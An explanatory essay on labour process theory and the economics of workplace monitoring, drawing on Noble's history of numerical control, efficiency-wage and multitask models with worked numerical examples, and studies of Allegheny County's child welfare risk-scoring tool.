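| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | General Electric, Gisholt and a few smaller firms, 1946–47 | John Parsons, an Air Force subcontractor, and then MIT, from 1949 |
| Source of the instructions | A machinist makes one part while a tape records the machine's movements | Programmers turn a drawing into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions |
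| Main drawback | Could not make the most complex aircraft parts | Needed programmers, mathematics and large computers |
| What became of it | General Electric never really marketed it | The Air Force paid to put over 100 machines in contractors' factories |

Noble gives several practical reasons why numerical control won out over record-playback. The Air Force wanted parts that required a machine to move in four or five directions at once, which record-playback could not do. Numerical control also promised bigger savings on templates and skilled wages. The most important reason was public money, as the military spent at least $62 million on developing and spreading the technology between 1949 and 1959. In 1955 its promoters got the Air Force to specify numerical control for the machine tools it was stockpiling, when the only complete machine was in the laboratory at MIT.

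He then adds that managers wanted control over machinists' work, a reason he thought other histories left out. General Electric began its automation project soon after a machinist-led strike, the biggest in its history, and kept the project secret. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for "something that will do what we say, not what we do". A consulting engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left control of speed and output with the machinist, whereas numerical control gave it to management, "and why shouldn't we have it?" General Electric's popular tape system could still record and play back a machinist's movements, but the company soon stopped mentioning this in its manuals. Technical limits cannot explain that omission, though a lack of interest among customers might.

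In an interview with Multinational Monitor (1984), Noble cited a study of metalworking in which direct labour made up about 10% of production costs but received 80% of the engineering effort. He found the mismatch suspicious, but engineers may have known how to save labour and had fewer ideas for reducing the cost of materials such as steel.

### What happened on the shop floor

Once the machines were in the factories, much of what managers had hoped for did not happen. They had planned to set piece rates by the running time of the tape, but operators had to keep correcting for worn cutters, uneven castings and programming errors. Many firms first put unskilled people on the machines but soon reversed this, because the machines were unreliable and a crash was expensive. Some gave the job to their most skilled workers and paid them a premium, but officially kept the job at the lower grade.

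Operators also continued to pace their work. They had a dial to slow the cutting when necessary, and Noble often found these dials set uniformly at 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by writing programs at 130% of the speed they wanted. With the dial at 70% or 80%, that works out at 91% or 104% of the intended speed, so the two adjustments roughly cancelled out. Other managers locked the dials, and then had trouble producing usable parts.

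Noble concluded that Braverman had been wrong to infer the outcome from managers' intentions. Struggles between employers and workers affect both the design of a technology and its use, and the struggles over its use can undo much of what was decided in its design.

Noble's comparison of two factories is good evidence for this, because the technology was nearly the same in both. A General Electric plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, and a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, made similar products with similar numbers of employees and the same types of machine. By then the machines had small computers that let operators change programs on the spot. At Lynn, the company did not let operators edit programs and often locked the controls. If a program failed on the night shift, when no programmers were around, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning. At Kongsberg, all the operators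 had learned programming and routinely rewrote programs for safety, quality or convenience, and a programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best".

Kongsberg had a powerful union, which had hired its own computer researchers and appointed a "data shop steward" to examine new systems. Noble called the factory unusual even for Norway. The comparison shows that the machine did not require the locks, but with only two plants it cannot show which of their many differences mattered.

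He also describes a company that let operators in one part of a shop work without foremen or punch clocks, schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale improved, and turnover, absenteeism and scrap fell. The company ended the experiment anyway, citing the cost of extending the operators' bonus to other areas. The union's business agent said that managers were losing control of the workforce, and both explanations may be right.

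### What critics said of Noble

Noble expanded the essay into a book, *Forces of Production* (1984), which the journalist James Fallows reviewed for the New York Review of Books. B. Kuttner, president of the Michigan company Computer Tool and Die Systems, wrote in to object. He estimated that about 90% of numerically controlled machines were in job shops, small businesses that make parts to order, and said he had never seen one succeed there without an experienced machinist in charge. That machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it, which Kuttner called "the opposite of deskilling".

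Fallows, who thought the book partly masterful and partly overstated, disputed the 90% figure. In a 1983 trade survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60% of numerically controlled equipment, but they also had 60% of all machine tools, so by then they were no more likely than smaller plants to have chosen numerical control. Kuttner accepted that aerospace firms, which Noble had studied, did separate programming from cutting. His letter is therefore a good reason not to generalise from aerospace, but it does not contradict Noble's account of that industry.

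Historians were also divided, according to *David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in Technology and Culture. Carroll Pursell expected the book to become a classic. Merritt Roe Smith admired the research but complained that Noble neglected basic chronology and economic explanations of innovation. David Brody, who shared Noble's interest in workers' control of the shop floor, found the approach dogmatic and pointed out that the military and corporations wanted different things. This difference matters because most of the money came from the Air Force, while the frankest remarks about control came from people at General Electric. The Air Force would probably have paid for numerical control even if machinists had been docile. Still, Noble's evidence makes it likely that the wish for control helped end the use of record-playback for simpler parts, for which it would have been adequate.

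### The core theory

By the late 1980s researchers had produced a large pile of case studies that pointed in different directions. Paul Thompson and others responded with a "core theory", a short statement of what the studies had in common. As Thompson (2009), in *Labour Process Theory and Critical Management Studies*, recalls, part of the aim was to separate strong tendencies from particular outcomes, such as deskilling, that people associated with Braverman. In Qin and Cheon's summary it has four principles:

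- Workers produce surplus value in the labour process, which therefore has a privileged place in explaining the economy.
- Competition forces employers to keep changing how they produce.
- Employers need some system of control, because buying labour power does not guarantee the work.
- Capital and labour are in a "structured antagonism", but employers also need workers' initiative and cooperation, so workers' responses range from resistance through accommodation to consent.

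Harley credits the phrase "structured antagonism" to Paul Edwards (not the Edwards who wrote *Contested Terrain*). Edwards and Hodder (2022), in *Conflict and control in the contemporary workplace*, complain that people often misinterpret it. It does not mean that workers and managers are always fighting. Smith explains that the conflict of interest lies in the relationship itself and does not depend on anyone's attitude. Ana may like her supervisor and be proud of the hotel, but the hotel is still trying to get more effort from her for the same wage. Researchers have to work out case by case how that conflict affects behaviour on a given day.

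The core theory is more cautious than Braverman's. Thompson writes that there is "no imperative to deskilling", only an imperative to cheapen labour. Employers may do this by simplifying jobs or by moving into a line of business that needs more skilled people. An employer's need for control also doesn't determine which kind of control it will choose. The theory is therefore consistent with AI tools that reduce the judgement a job requires and with tools that increase it.

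That caution makes the theory harder to refute. It would count against the theory if competing firms regularly bought tools that gave workers more say and brought no gain in cost, output, quality or staff retention, but few people would expect that anyway. Useful predictions require adding facts about a particular industry, such as how easily the employer can replace its workers. *Labour process theory* (2024), a recent restatement, describes the approach in much this way, as fixed principles combined with flexible categories for labour power and control.

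Some Marxists think the core theory conceded too much. In *A Labour Process to Nowhere*, Cohen objected that the debate had replaced exploitation with "something called 'control'". The objection is a useful warning against studying workplace AI by counting cameras and dashboards while ignoring pay and effort. For example, an attendant who has 20 rooms to clean and no countdown may be worse off than one who has 15 rooms and a countdown.

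### The theory in computing research

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, have described many workplaces closely. Qin and Cheon want them to explain more, and reviewed the field's work so far. They searched the titles and abstracts of its leading conferences and journals for "labor" or "labour" and found 483 papers. They kept the 223 that used the word more than in passing. A second search, for terms such as "worker", "manager" and "Marx", found 952 more papers, of which they kept 90. The final set of 313 papers extends to November 2025.

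Much of this literature is about control and how workers get around it. London bus drivers, for example, left performance monitors switched off, or drove just well enough to keep expectations low. Other papers deal with emotional labour or with hidden work such as patchwork. Qin and Cheon mainly object that researchers often record workers' hardships and then design something to relieve them, without asking what causes them. An app that logs hours can help someone prove that an employer withheld wages, but it doesn't change a schedule that breaks the day into fragments and leaves the time in between unpaid.

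They praise Moradi and colleagues' study of self-checkout kiosks for explaining how the harm comes about. Flaws in the kiosks' design turned customers into "problem-makers" and cashiers into "police", and brought the two into conflict.

Qin and Cheon call their review illustrative. One of them read selected papers, using the theory as a guide and concentrating on the passages about labour. They do not count how many of the 313 papers describe a problem without explaining it, so the review is better evidence of what the theory could add than of how often researchers do not use it. The theory can also mislead, because someone who expects to find exploitation may overlook a plain mistake, such as the one US West made about its telephone operators.

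As early as 1982, a paper at the field's main conference raised this concern, warning that human factors research resembled Taylor's scientific management. According to Qin and Cheon, nobody had cited it by the time they wrote.

### Objections and replies

Many of Braverman's critics accused him of romanticising craft work as well as portraying workers as passive. Friedman, Burawoy and Noble answered the complaint about passivity. The complaint about craft matters more for devalued occupations such as home care, because aides had no earlier period when employers respected their skill and left the planning to them. For aides, the comparison should be more modest, between what they could decide before a tool was introduced and what they can decide afterwards.

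Technology also creates skill. Adler's (1987) review, *Automation and skill*, found that the latest studies, in several countries, leaned towards upgrading, and that automation generally worked best where it enhanced people's skills. Thompson agrees that employers now want more from workers, including their tacit knowledge and their emotions, but adds that these greater demands have come with closer surveillance and more targets. In the 2001 UK Skills Survey, autonomy fell most sharply among technical and professional staff. Measuring skill alone will therefore not reveal whether a job that requires more knowledge also leaves workers less room to use it.

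Skill is difficult to measure. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, notes that employers and others often class very complex work as unskilled because low-status groups do it. If an aide's job is already in the lowest pay grade, a tool could deskill the work without changing the grade.

A further objection is that employers seldom buy technology to control anyone. According to Qin and Cheon, Thompson concedes that control is rarely the stated purpose, but maintains that the wish to manage labour is often an unstated justification. However, a critic can attribute unstated motives to any purchase. Craig Littler, another labour process theorist, relied less on motive. He argued that firms buy technology to deal with bottlenecks, such as delays or uneven demand, and then adapt their methods of control to the new arrangement. A home care agency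 might buy scheduling software just to fill shifts, and later find that it also has a record of every shift an aide declined.

When motive matters, the best evidence comes from choices between designs that would produce much the same output but give workers different amounts of control. Examples are whether to use record-playback for simple parts and whether to show workers a list of rooms or a countdown. Noble warns against relying on the business case for a purchase, because people who want a machine can usually find figures to justify it, and firms rarely check afterwards whether the figures were right.

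Feminist critics object that the theory starts when the worker arrives at work. Somebody has to raise, feed and nurse workers before an employer can hire them, and for most of history women have done this without pay. Qin and Cheon acknowledge the gap in a footnote, along with the complaint that Burawoy ignored the effect of ideas about gender on consent. They reply that unpaid care increasingly becomes paid work, often for migrant women, and that the theory can apply to that work.

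This extends the theory to home care but doesn't explain why home care pays so little. It also leaves unclear what role control plays. An aide who stays an extra half hour because her client is frightened gives the agency free work without being prompted by a supervisor, a quota or a game. Labour process theorists could call this consent, but it comes from her attachment to the client, which the agency did not have to manufacture. Such an agency may have little need for software that makes aides work harder. It has more reason to buy software that cuts other costs, such as the coordinator's phone calls.

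Many social workers and teachers work for public agencies, which do not sell what they produce for a profit, so the principles about surplus value and competition do not apply to them directly. The principle of the open contract still applies, because a county that pays a social worker a salary, like a private employer, has to find out whether it is getting the work it wants. Smith allows for production with public purposes, but the theory's standard explanation of why employers keep pressing workers for more depends on profit.

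In a public agency, budgets and performance targets take the place of competition in this explanation. Thompson notes that public-sector professionals increasingly face audits, targets and codes of conduct. These pressures can resemble competition, since a manager with a fixed budget and a rising caseload also needs more work from each hour of pay. But the manager cannot keep the savings as profit, and has to answer to politicians, courts and newspapers. The manager might therefore buy a risk score because it makes decisions easier to defend, even if it saves no time.

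## When does a tool that harms workers still pay the employer?

Labour process theory explains why an employer who has hired labour power still has to get work out of it. Economists study the same problem with models of monitoring, which they can use to calculate who gains from a tool and by how much. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) developed the best-known model in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* to explain why wages do not fall far enough for everyone who wants a job to have one. They reasoned that watching workers costs money, so employers pay enough to make the job worth keeping.

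### The wage that secures effort

A version that lasts a single hour contains most of the idea. A night cleaner could get an income of b elsewhere. Working properly costs her c, the smallest sum that would make up for the effort. If she slacks, the employer catches her with probability p, and she then loses the wage w and falls back on b. She ends up with w − c if she works, and on average with (1 − p)w + pb if she slacks. She therefore works as long as

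w − c ≥ (1 − p)w + pb.

Taking (1 − p)w from both sides leaves pw − c ≥ pb, so the lowest wage that secures her effort is

w = b + c/p.

An employer who caught every slacker (p = 1) would pay b + c, just enough to make the job worth taking. If it caught fewer, it would have to pay more, and economists call the excess a rent.

Suppose b is $10, c is $2, and the employer catches one slacker in four. The wage is then 10 + 2/0.25 = $18, and after the cost of her effort the cleaner is $6 better off than she would be elsewhere. If a monitoring tool raises p to 0.5, the wage she needs falls to 10 + 2/0.5 = $14, and her advantage shrinks to $2. If the tool costs $1 an hour, the employer gains $3 an hour and the cleaner loses $4. She does the same work with the same effort, so the tool adds no output and leaves the two of them together $1 an hour worse off.

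Acemoglu and Newman (2002), in *The labor market and corporate structure*, describe this sort of monitoring as a type of rent-seeking, because firms spend real resources to move income from workers to themselves. In their model, firms without outside intervention always spend more on monitoring than would maximise total output after subtracting the costs of effort and supervision.

To lower a cleaner's pay by $4, employers are more likely to hold wages down for several years or hire new cleaners at the lower rate than to make the cut overnight. This makes the loss hard to trace to the tool.

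The model also assumes that the employer never accuses an honest worker. If the tool wrongly flags her with probability f when she works properly, the wage becomes b + c/(p − f), because hard work no longer fully protects her from being flagged. With p = 0.5 and f = 0.25, the employer again offers $18. An inaccurate tool can therefore be useless for securing effort, though an employer could still save money by withholding pay from workers who did the work.

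### Higher pay and a worse job

In practice, employers can ask for more effort as well as pay less for it. Let e be the cleaner's effort. Each unit of effort produces $8 of output, and her total effort costs her e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The employer must now pay w = 10 + e²/(2p). One more unit of effort adds 8 to output and e/p to the wage, so the employer raises e until these two amounts are equal, at e = 8p.

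| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 4 | 6 |
| Output | $32 | $48 |
| Wage | $26 | $34 |
| Cost of effort to the cleaner | $8 | $18 |
| Cleaner's net gain over b | $8 | $6 |
| Employer's profit, before paying for the tool | $6 | $14 |

Closer monitoring raises the worker's pay by $8 and the cost of her effort by $10, leaving her $2 worse off. She would seem to have benefited if judged by payroll alone, because it records her pay but not her effort.

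Before the cost of the tool, the employer gains $8 and the cleaner loses $2, for a joint gain of $6. If the tool costs less than $6, the employer could compensate the cleaner for her $2 loss and still profit, but nothing in the model requires it to. If the tool costs between $6 and $8, the employer will still buy it, even though the two of them are worse off in total.

Even in a model built around slacking, better monitoring does not always hurt workers. Its effect depends on how much monitoring there is to begin with. The cleaner's net gain is 32p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 increases her gain from $7.68 to $8 and the employer's profit from $2.80 to $6. An employer who can check very little asks for little and pays little, and below about p = 0.31 it would not offer the job at all. Above 0.5, better monitoring reduces her gain, and at p = 1 she works hardest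 and earns most but is no better off than she would be elsewhere.

### Power-biased technological change

Guy and Skott applied this kind of reasoning to a whole economy in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality* (2005), and published a shorter version as *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change* (Skott and Guy, 2007). They define a worker's power as her ability to affect the employer's results through what she does on the job. Technology is power-biased if it changes that ability more for some workers than for others. They offered the idea as a rival to skill-biased technological change, the usual explanation for why pay became more unequal in the United States and Britain from the late 1970s. According to that explanation, computers raised the demand for skilled people.

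Guy and Skott model two groups of workers who are identical except in how closely firms can monitor them. Each worker chooses how hard to work by weighing the effort against the risk of losing the job. Each firm sets its own wages, and there are no unions. Guy and Skott then improve the monitoring of one group, the "low-power" workers, and calculate what happens to everyone.

Better monitoring gets more effort out of each low-power worker but, unlike in the cleaner example, does not directly cut the worker's premium. With the numbers Guy and Skott chose, firms always pay 1.25 times the value of being unemployed. What happens to jobs and pay depends on whether firms have a use for the extra effort. If cleaners' work can easily replace other people's, firms want more of it, but if an office needs only so much cleaning, harder-working cleaners mean fewer jobs or lower pay. Economists measure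 how easily one kind of labour can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is low when replacement is difficult.

| Low-power workers | Effort | Wage | Unemployment | Welfare of those in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring | 0.45 | 4.45 | 21% | 3.73 |
| Strong monitoring, elasticity 1 | 0.72 | 5.73 | 18% | 4.78 |
| Strong monitoring, elasticity 0.5 | 0.69 | 4.63 | 19% | 3.86 |
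| Strong monitoring, elasticity 0.2 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 21% | 2.70 |
| Strong monitoring, elasticity 0.09 | 0.61 | 2.55 | 25% | 2.12 |

Low-power workers work harder in every case and fall behind the other group in pay. But their wages drop only when the elasticity is low, and their unemployment ends up higher only when the elasticity is very low. Guy and Skott call 0.5 perhaps the most plausible value, and at 0.5 low-power workers finish slightly better off than they began. They relied on estimates for groups that differ in skill because they knew of none for groups that differ in power. The model therefore shows that closer monitoring could produce lower pay, harder work and higher unemployment together, but not that it usually does.

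In another of their calculations, which assumes one kind of worker, a firm adopts a technique that is 25% less productive but easier to monitor. Profit rises from 1.40 to 1.54, while the wage falls from 4.91 to 4.12. If productivity had stayed the same, better monitoring would have raised the wage to 5.53. So a firm can profit from switching to a less productive method that is easier to monitor, which means that a profitable tool is not necessarily efficient.

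### Evidence on pay, effort and control

Truck drivers are the clearest example in Guy and Skott's (2013) *Technology, power and the political economy of inequality*. Before the 1980s, an employer had only a vague idea of where a truck was, and a late driver could blame the traffic. Satellite tracking ended that without changing the skill that driving required. The paper reports that drivers' wages fell while trucking executives' pay rose. But Congress had deregulated the American industry in 1980, and the resulting competition would have pushed drivers' wages down even without tracking.

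Most technologies are harder to classify. Bar-code scanners reduced cashiers' power by stopping them from undercharging their friends, but also reduced the skill required by making the till easier to operate. Pay data can also mislead. Guy and Skott cite a study in which German workers earned about as much extra for using a pencil at work as for using a computer, and a shortage of pencils is not a plausible explanation.

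Effort is a better test. The economist Francis Green found that British workers' effort rose during the 1990s and attributed a large part of the rise to technology. Power bias can explain this rise, whereas the standard skill-based explanation does not show why people would work harder.

Later research on pay is mixed. *Occupational Autonomy and Wage Divergence* (Rabensteiner and Guschanski, 2025) found a growing wage premium in Western Europe for jobs that give workers control over how they work. An earlier version, *Autonomy and wage divergence*, found that wages in such jobs grew significantly faster between 2003 and 2018. That fits the theory, though autonomy is only indirect evidence about monitoring. *Essays on Wage Polarization* (Cieplinski, 2018) measured supervision by how often jobs involve supervisory activities and found no trade-off between supervision and individual wages. The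 cleaner's formula implies one, but this measure may miss supervision by software.

Menon, Salvatori and Zwysen (2020), in *The Effect of Computer Use on Work Discretion and Work Intensity*, studied 15 European Union countries between 1995 and 2015, when the share of workers using computers rose from 40% to over 60%. In the working-paper version, *The effect of computer use on job quality*, they report that computer use increased discretion and had little or no effect on intensity. Discretion still declined over the period, but apparently for other reasons. This is good evidence against a general claim that computers make jobs worse, but weaker evidence about monitoring, since a driver whom the employer tracks by satellite may never touch a computer.

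### A care visit with only the minutes logged

The cleaner's job has one dimension, effort, but most jobs have several. Software records some of them better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when some parts of a job are harder to measure. Their main example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to concentrate on what the tests covered. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave their classes the answers.

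Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it between tasks as the employer asks. Suppose a home care aide willingly brings ten units of attention to each visit. She can spend them on keeping to the schedule, which an app logs in minutes, or on the client's comfort, which nobody records. Suppose also that the visit's value is the product of the two amounts, since a punctual visit that leaves the client frightened is worth little.

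On a flat wage, the agency can ask for five units of each, and the visit is worth 25. If the agency adds a bonus for punctuality, however small, an aide who cares only about pay and total effort puts all ten units into the schedule. The log improves from five to ten, and the value of the visit falls to zero. An aide who is fond of the client might move only three units, but the value of the visit would still fall to 8 × 2 = 16, while the log improved to eight.

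Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that when the unmeasured part of a job is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus for the measured part, even if it can measure that part perfectly. Their argument gives even a selfish employer a reason not to tie the aide's pay to the measured part of the job. It also fits evidence they cite from the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use outside representatives, when individual sales were hard to measure.

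The reason not to offer the bonus disappears if the agency does not bear the loss. If whoever funds the care pays per logged visit and never learns how comfortable the client was, the agency's return depends only on the schedule, so the bonus is profitable. The client then gets a worse visit unless the aide stays on unpaid.

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that bonuses for one task become more attractive as the competing tasks get easier to measure. A program that claimed to score comfort from the client's tone of voice would make the agency more confident in rewarding speed, wrongly so if the scores were inaccurate. The agency could instead split the job, with one aide doing the timed tasks and another keeping the client company. Their theory favours such a split, with stronger incentives and more effort in the job that is easier to measure.

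### When an assistant makes the job worse

Tools that help with the work can also harm workers. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier and careful work only slightly easier. Under that assumption, employers need to offer more incentive to get careful work, because workers have more to gain by doing work that is only passable.

Suppose careful work costs a worker $6 an hour and always yields a result worth $24. Passable work costs her $4 and yields that result three times in four. She could net $1 elsewhere. The employer must pay $8 per good result for her to choose careful work, which leaves a profit of $16. An AI assistant then cuts the cost of passable work to $3. The employer would now have to pay $12 for careful work, leaving a profit of $12. It can make $14 by accepting passable work and paying an average of $4. The worker's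 pay halves and she loses her $1 advantage over going elsewhere, but the employer's profit also falls, from $16 to $14.

Fahn and colleagues show that this can happen even though both sides lose, because workers may start using the assistant on their own. But if the worker had a better alternative and could get $4 elsewhere, the employer would keep the careful job and have to raise her pay from $10 to $12.

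### When the employer has to hold back

In all these examples, being able to leave protects workers less than it seems to. If the cleaner's outside income rises from $10 to $12, her wage rises by $2 with or without the monitoring tool, and the tool still saves the employer $4. Acemoglu and Newman found the same in Shapiro and Stiglitz's original model, where a tighter labour market raises wages but leaves monitoring unchanged.

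The result changes if a worker does better by resigning than by being dismissed, since a dismissed worker might lose a bonus or a reference. Suppose the cleaner could resign and take an equally demanding job at $18, but would get only $10 after a dismissal. Her employer then has to match the $18, and that wage discourages slacking even without the tool. This holds only if such jobs are available in practice. Naidu and Posner (2020), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, argue that employers' power to hold down wages is widespread, and that much of it exists even where many employers compete. Stratton (2026), in *Motivation Under Monopsony*, models workers who rarely receive outside offers. In the model, unexpectedly good work earns them small raises, but unexpectedly poor work leads to large pay cuts or the end of the job, so a more detailed performance record is mostly a risk for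 them.

A wage floor works more directly. With a minimum of $18, the cleaner's employer would save nothing by buying the tool, and with any floor above $17 the tool would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu and Newman expect a floor to reduce both monitoring and employment, whereas Skott (2023), in *Earnings Inequality, Power Bias, and Mismatch*, argues that a higher minimum wage can raise employment. The prediction that monitoring would fall does not depend on which view of employment is right.

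Employers may also have to pay workers to put up with an unpleasant tool, but only once the workers are ready to leave. After the cleaner's wage falls to $14, she is still $2 better off than elsewhere. If the monitoring causes stress that she would pay $2 an hour to avoid, she stays, and the employer pays nothing for it. The tool would become unprofitable only if she would pay more than $5 an hour to avoid the stress, and by then she has lost her entire $6 advantage over working elsewhere.

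Monitoring is only one explanation for pay above the minimum. The textbook CORE Econ adds that firms want workers to stay, and Guy and Skott's 2013 paper also lists fairness and "gift exchange", in which workers return generous pay with extra effort. An employer that pays $18 to prevent resignations can't cut pay to $14 just because a camera makes its workers easier to monitor.

A tool that drives workers out still pays the employer if it saves more than it costs to replace them. If a tool saves $3 an hour per cleaner, it saves $6,000 per cleaner over a 2,000-hour year. If replacing a cleaner costs $4,000, the tool would have to cause 30 extra departures a year among 20 cleaners to cancel out the saving. If it saved only 30 cents an hour, three extra departures would be enough. Employers are therefore more likely to hold back from using such tools when the savings are small or when new workers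 take months to learn the job.

Close monitoring can also erode goodwill, so that workers stop giving help they used to give freely, such as covering for absent colleagues or warning managers of problems. If that help was worth more than $3 an hour, the employer would regret the purchase, but it would have to notice the loss, and such help seldom appears in the figures. Goodwill towards clients gives less protection, because an aide who resents the agency may still stay late for a client.

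In the cleaner's case, workers are safe from the tool when the employer knows that the extra pay, departures and lost goodwill it causes cost more than $3 an hour. Such protection is more likely for an experienced nurse during a shortage than for a home care aide. An aide who earns little more than she could elsewhere will leave over a small harm, but losing her costs the agency little if it can replace her quickly.

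## What happened when child welfare agencies introduced risk scores?

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year from people who suspect that a child is being abused or neglected. Agencies do not have the staff to visit every family. Social workers have only minutes to decide which ones to investigate (Grimon and Mills, *Better Together*, 2025).

Several short-staffed agencies turned to software. According to the paper on AI failure loops by Kawakami and colleagues, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, put out an open call for a tool to make these decisions more efficient. The county introduced the resulting Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. The county's hotline screeners can look up hundreds of data points about a family. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county wanted to condense these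 into one score because screeners struggled to use them systematically on every call.

### The score and its proxy

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version of the county's risk-scoring tool, which was used until November 2018. The tool used demographic data, the family's history with the agency, and records of crime, public mental health care and public assistance. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another predicted whether the county would place the child in foster care within two years if it did investigate. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the family's highest score across both models. If one child scored 1 and 15 on the two models and a sibling scored 10 and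 3, the screener saw 15.

The screener recommended whether to investigate, and a supervisor decided. A score of 15 or more counted as high risk. If the foster care model gave a score of 18 or more, the county required an investigation unless a supervisor overruled the score and recorded why. The tool did not affect decisions to investigate reports of outright abuse, because state law already required the county to investigate those.

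The second version dropped public assistance records. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, describe its score simply as the risk of placement in foster care.

Placement is a flawed proxy for maltreatment because it depends on the agency's own actions. One screener told the researchers that the risk of removal "is inherently going to be increased by our involvement". *AI Mismatches* (2025) points out that past decisions also reflect the biases of the staff who made them. But agency records contain few better measures. The same developers built the Colorado tool that Grimon and Mills tested, and they chose placement because it was one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in the records.

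The Allegheny score predicts foster care placement better than guessing. If one child later goes into foster care and another does not, the model gives the first child the higher score about 72% of the time, according to county figures that Grimon and Mills cite, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Immediate danger

Screeners, by contrast, were trained and legally required to judge immediate risks to the child. One supervisor gave the example of a 15-year-old who is reported only for missing school, which does not put him in danger. He can still get a high score if his family has a long record with public services.

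A score could also seem too low to a screener. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. By default, the county would not have investigated a report with such a low score, but the screener thought the allegation was serious, especially after a similar earlier report, and decided to recommend an investigation.

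The developers had chosen the two-year horizon to balance screeners' focus on the present. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department said that getting screeners to trust the score was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues found problems beyond distrust. Some workers rejected long-term prediction as a basis for screening. Others were willing to consider it but did not know how to weigh a risk over two years against the allegation they had just heard.

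### Complaints and disagreements

Most of what researchers know about these workers comes from two visits in July 2021, when a team observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The team watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation using the score. Kawakami and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both used this material, so their papers cover the same 13 people.

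By then the county had used the tool for nearly five years. It had surveyed workers after the developers built the model, but had mainly checked that they understood a brief training session. Few workers knew what data the score used. The county published the model's documentation online but deliberately told its screeners little, so that they could not adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. The screeners experimented anyway, guessing scores as a game or comparing scores with and without a particular relative. One supervisor saw a score drop from 14 to 7 for no apparent reason.

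Workers could submit comments when they thought a score was wrong. Several described the replies as unhelpful, dismissive or even hostile, and some stopped commenting. Workers did get one change in 2018, when the developers added the type of allegation to the model because workers wanted the score to reflect it. But screeners could choose only from a fixed list, with entries such as "Neglect" and "Parent/Child Conflict", so the details of a call still had no effect on the score.

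The evidence that workers were expected not to disagree with the risk scores "too often" is fairly indirect. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often supervisors overruled mandatory investigations. Workers did not know whether the team had set a limit on overrides, but they believed they had exceeded one in some months. Some said they had followed a high score against their own judgement so that nobody could accuse them of not using the tool. The later paper on failure loops presents this expectation as a requirement and adds that workers feared for their jobs, which goes further than the 2022 account. Supervisors also disagreed with the scores quite often. Cheng and colleagues found that they declined to investigate 21% of the children whose scores called for a mandatory investigation.

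Workers may have underestimated the score's influence on them. One screener said the score had never changed a recommendation, but later switched to recommending an investigation because the score was high, while a researcher was watching.

One screener hated the tool and thought it should have no role, but all four supervisors and some screeners used the score when they were unsure. One found it a useful check on personal bias in cases such as a dirty house. Many wanted an explanation of the score, such as its three biggest influences, particularly when it fell in the middle range. Some wanted to remove a factor and see how the score changed. Others wanted help justifying decisions to the caseworkers who investigate, since caseworkers never see the score. In the failure-loop paper, Kawakami and colleagues also report that workers would have preferred software that helped them make sense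 of the evidence in a case over software that predicted its outcome from administrative records.

### Discretion and racial disparities

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more and nobody else. The county never had such a policy, but critics feared that it might one day automate the decision. Just before the paper was published, the county sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) redid the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the same paper. The table covers cases in which workers had a choice.

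| Who or what decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The score alone, hypothetically | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

When workers used the tool, the racial gap in their decisions was less than half what the score alone would have produced. They were mostly not trying to narrow it, and one supervisor called the result "not the intention, just the outcome". Workers discounted scores they thought reflected a family's long record with public agencies rather than danger to the child, and Black families tend to have longer records. Five screeners, however, said they took into account racial bias in who gets reported.

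But workers with the tool investigated almost the same share of each group as workers had before it, so they may largely have carried on as usual. A technical fault also weakens the comparison. It produced wrong scores for some families until December 2017, but the researchers used the corrected scores, so they sometimes counted workers as disagreeing with a number those workers had never seen. An earlier analysis of the faulty scores found that workers were good at spotting and overruling them. A gap in investigation rates is also not necessarily unfair, since children in one group may face more danger than children in another.

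One screener guessed that following the score every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers. The guess was too high, but in the corrected data, following the score would still have meant investigating about 27% more children in these discretionary cases.

The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the first analysis, the score alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. In the corrected analysis, the workers were right for 50.4% and the score alone for 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could say which was more accurate. A decision to investigate counted as right if the child went into foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. The workers were not trying to predict either event.

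### The county's case

The county says the tool adds information and does not replace clinical judgement. Its supporters argue that screeners have biases too, and that an agency should not leave useful records unread when a child's safety is at stake. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes two reviews of the tool. Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill analysed its ethics before the county introduced it, and independent researchers evaluated its effects afterwards.

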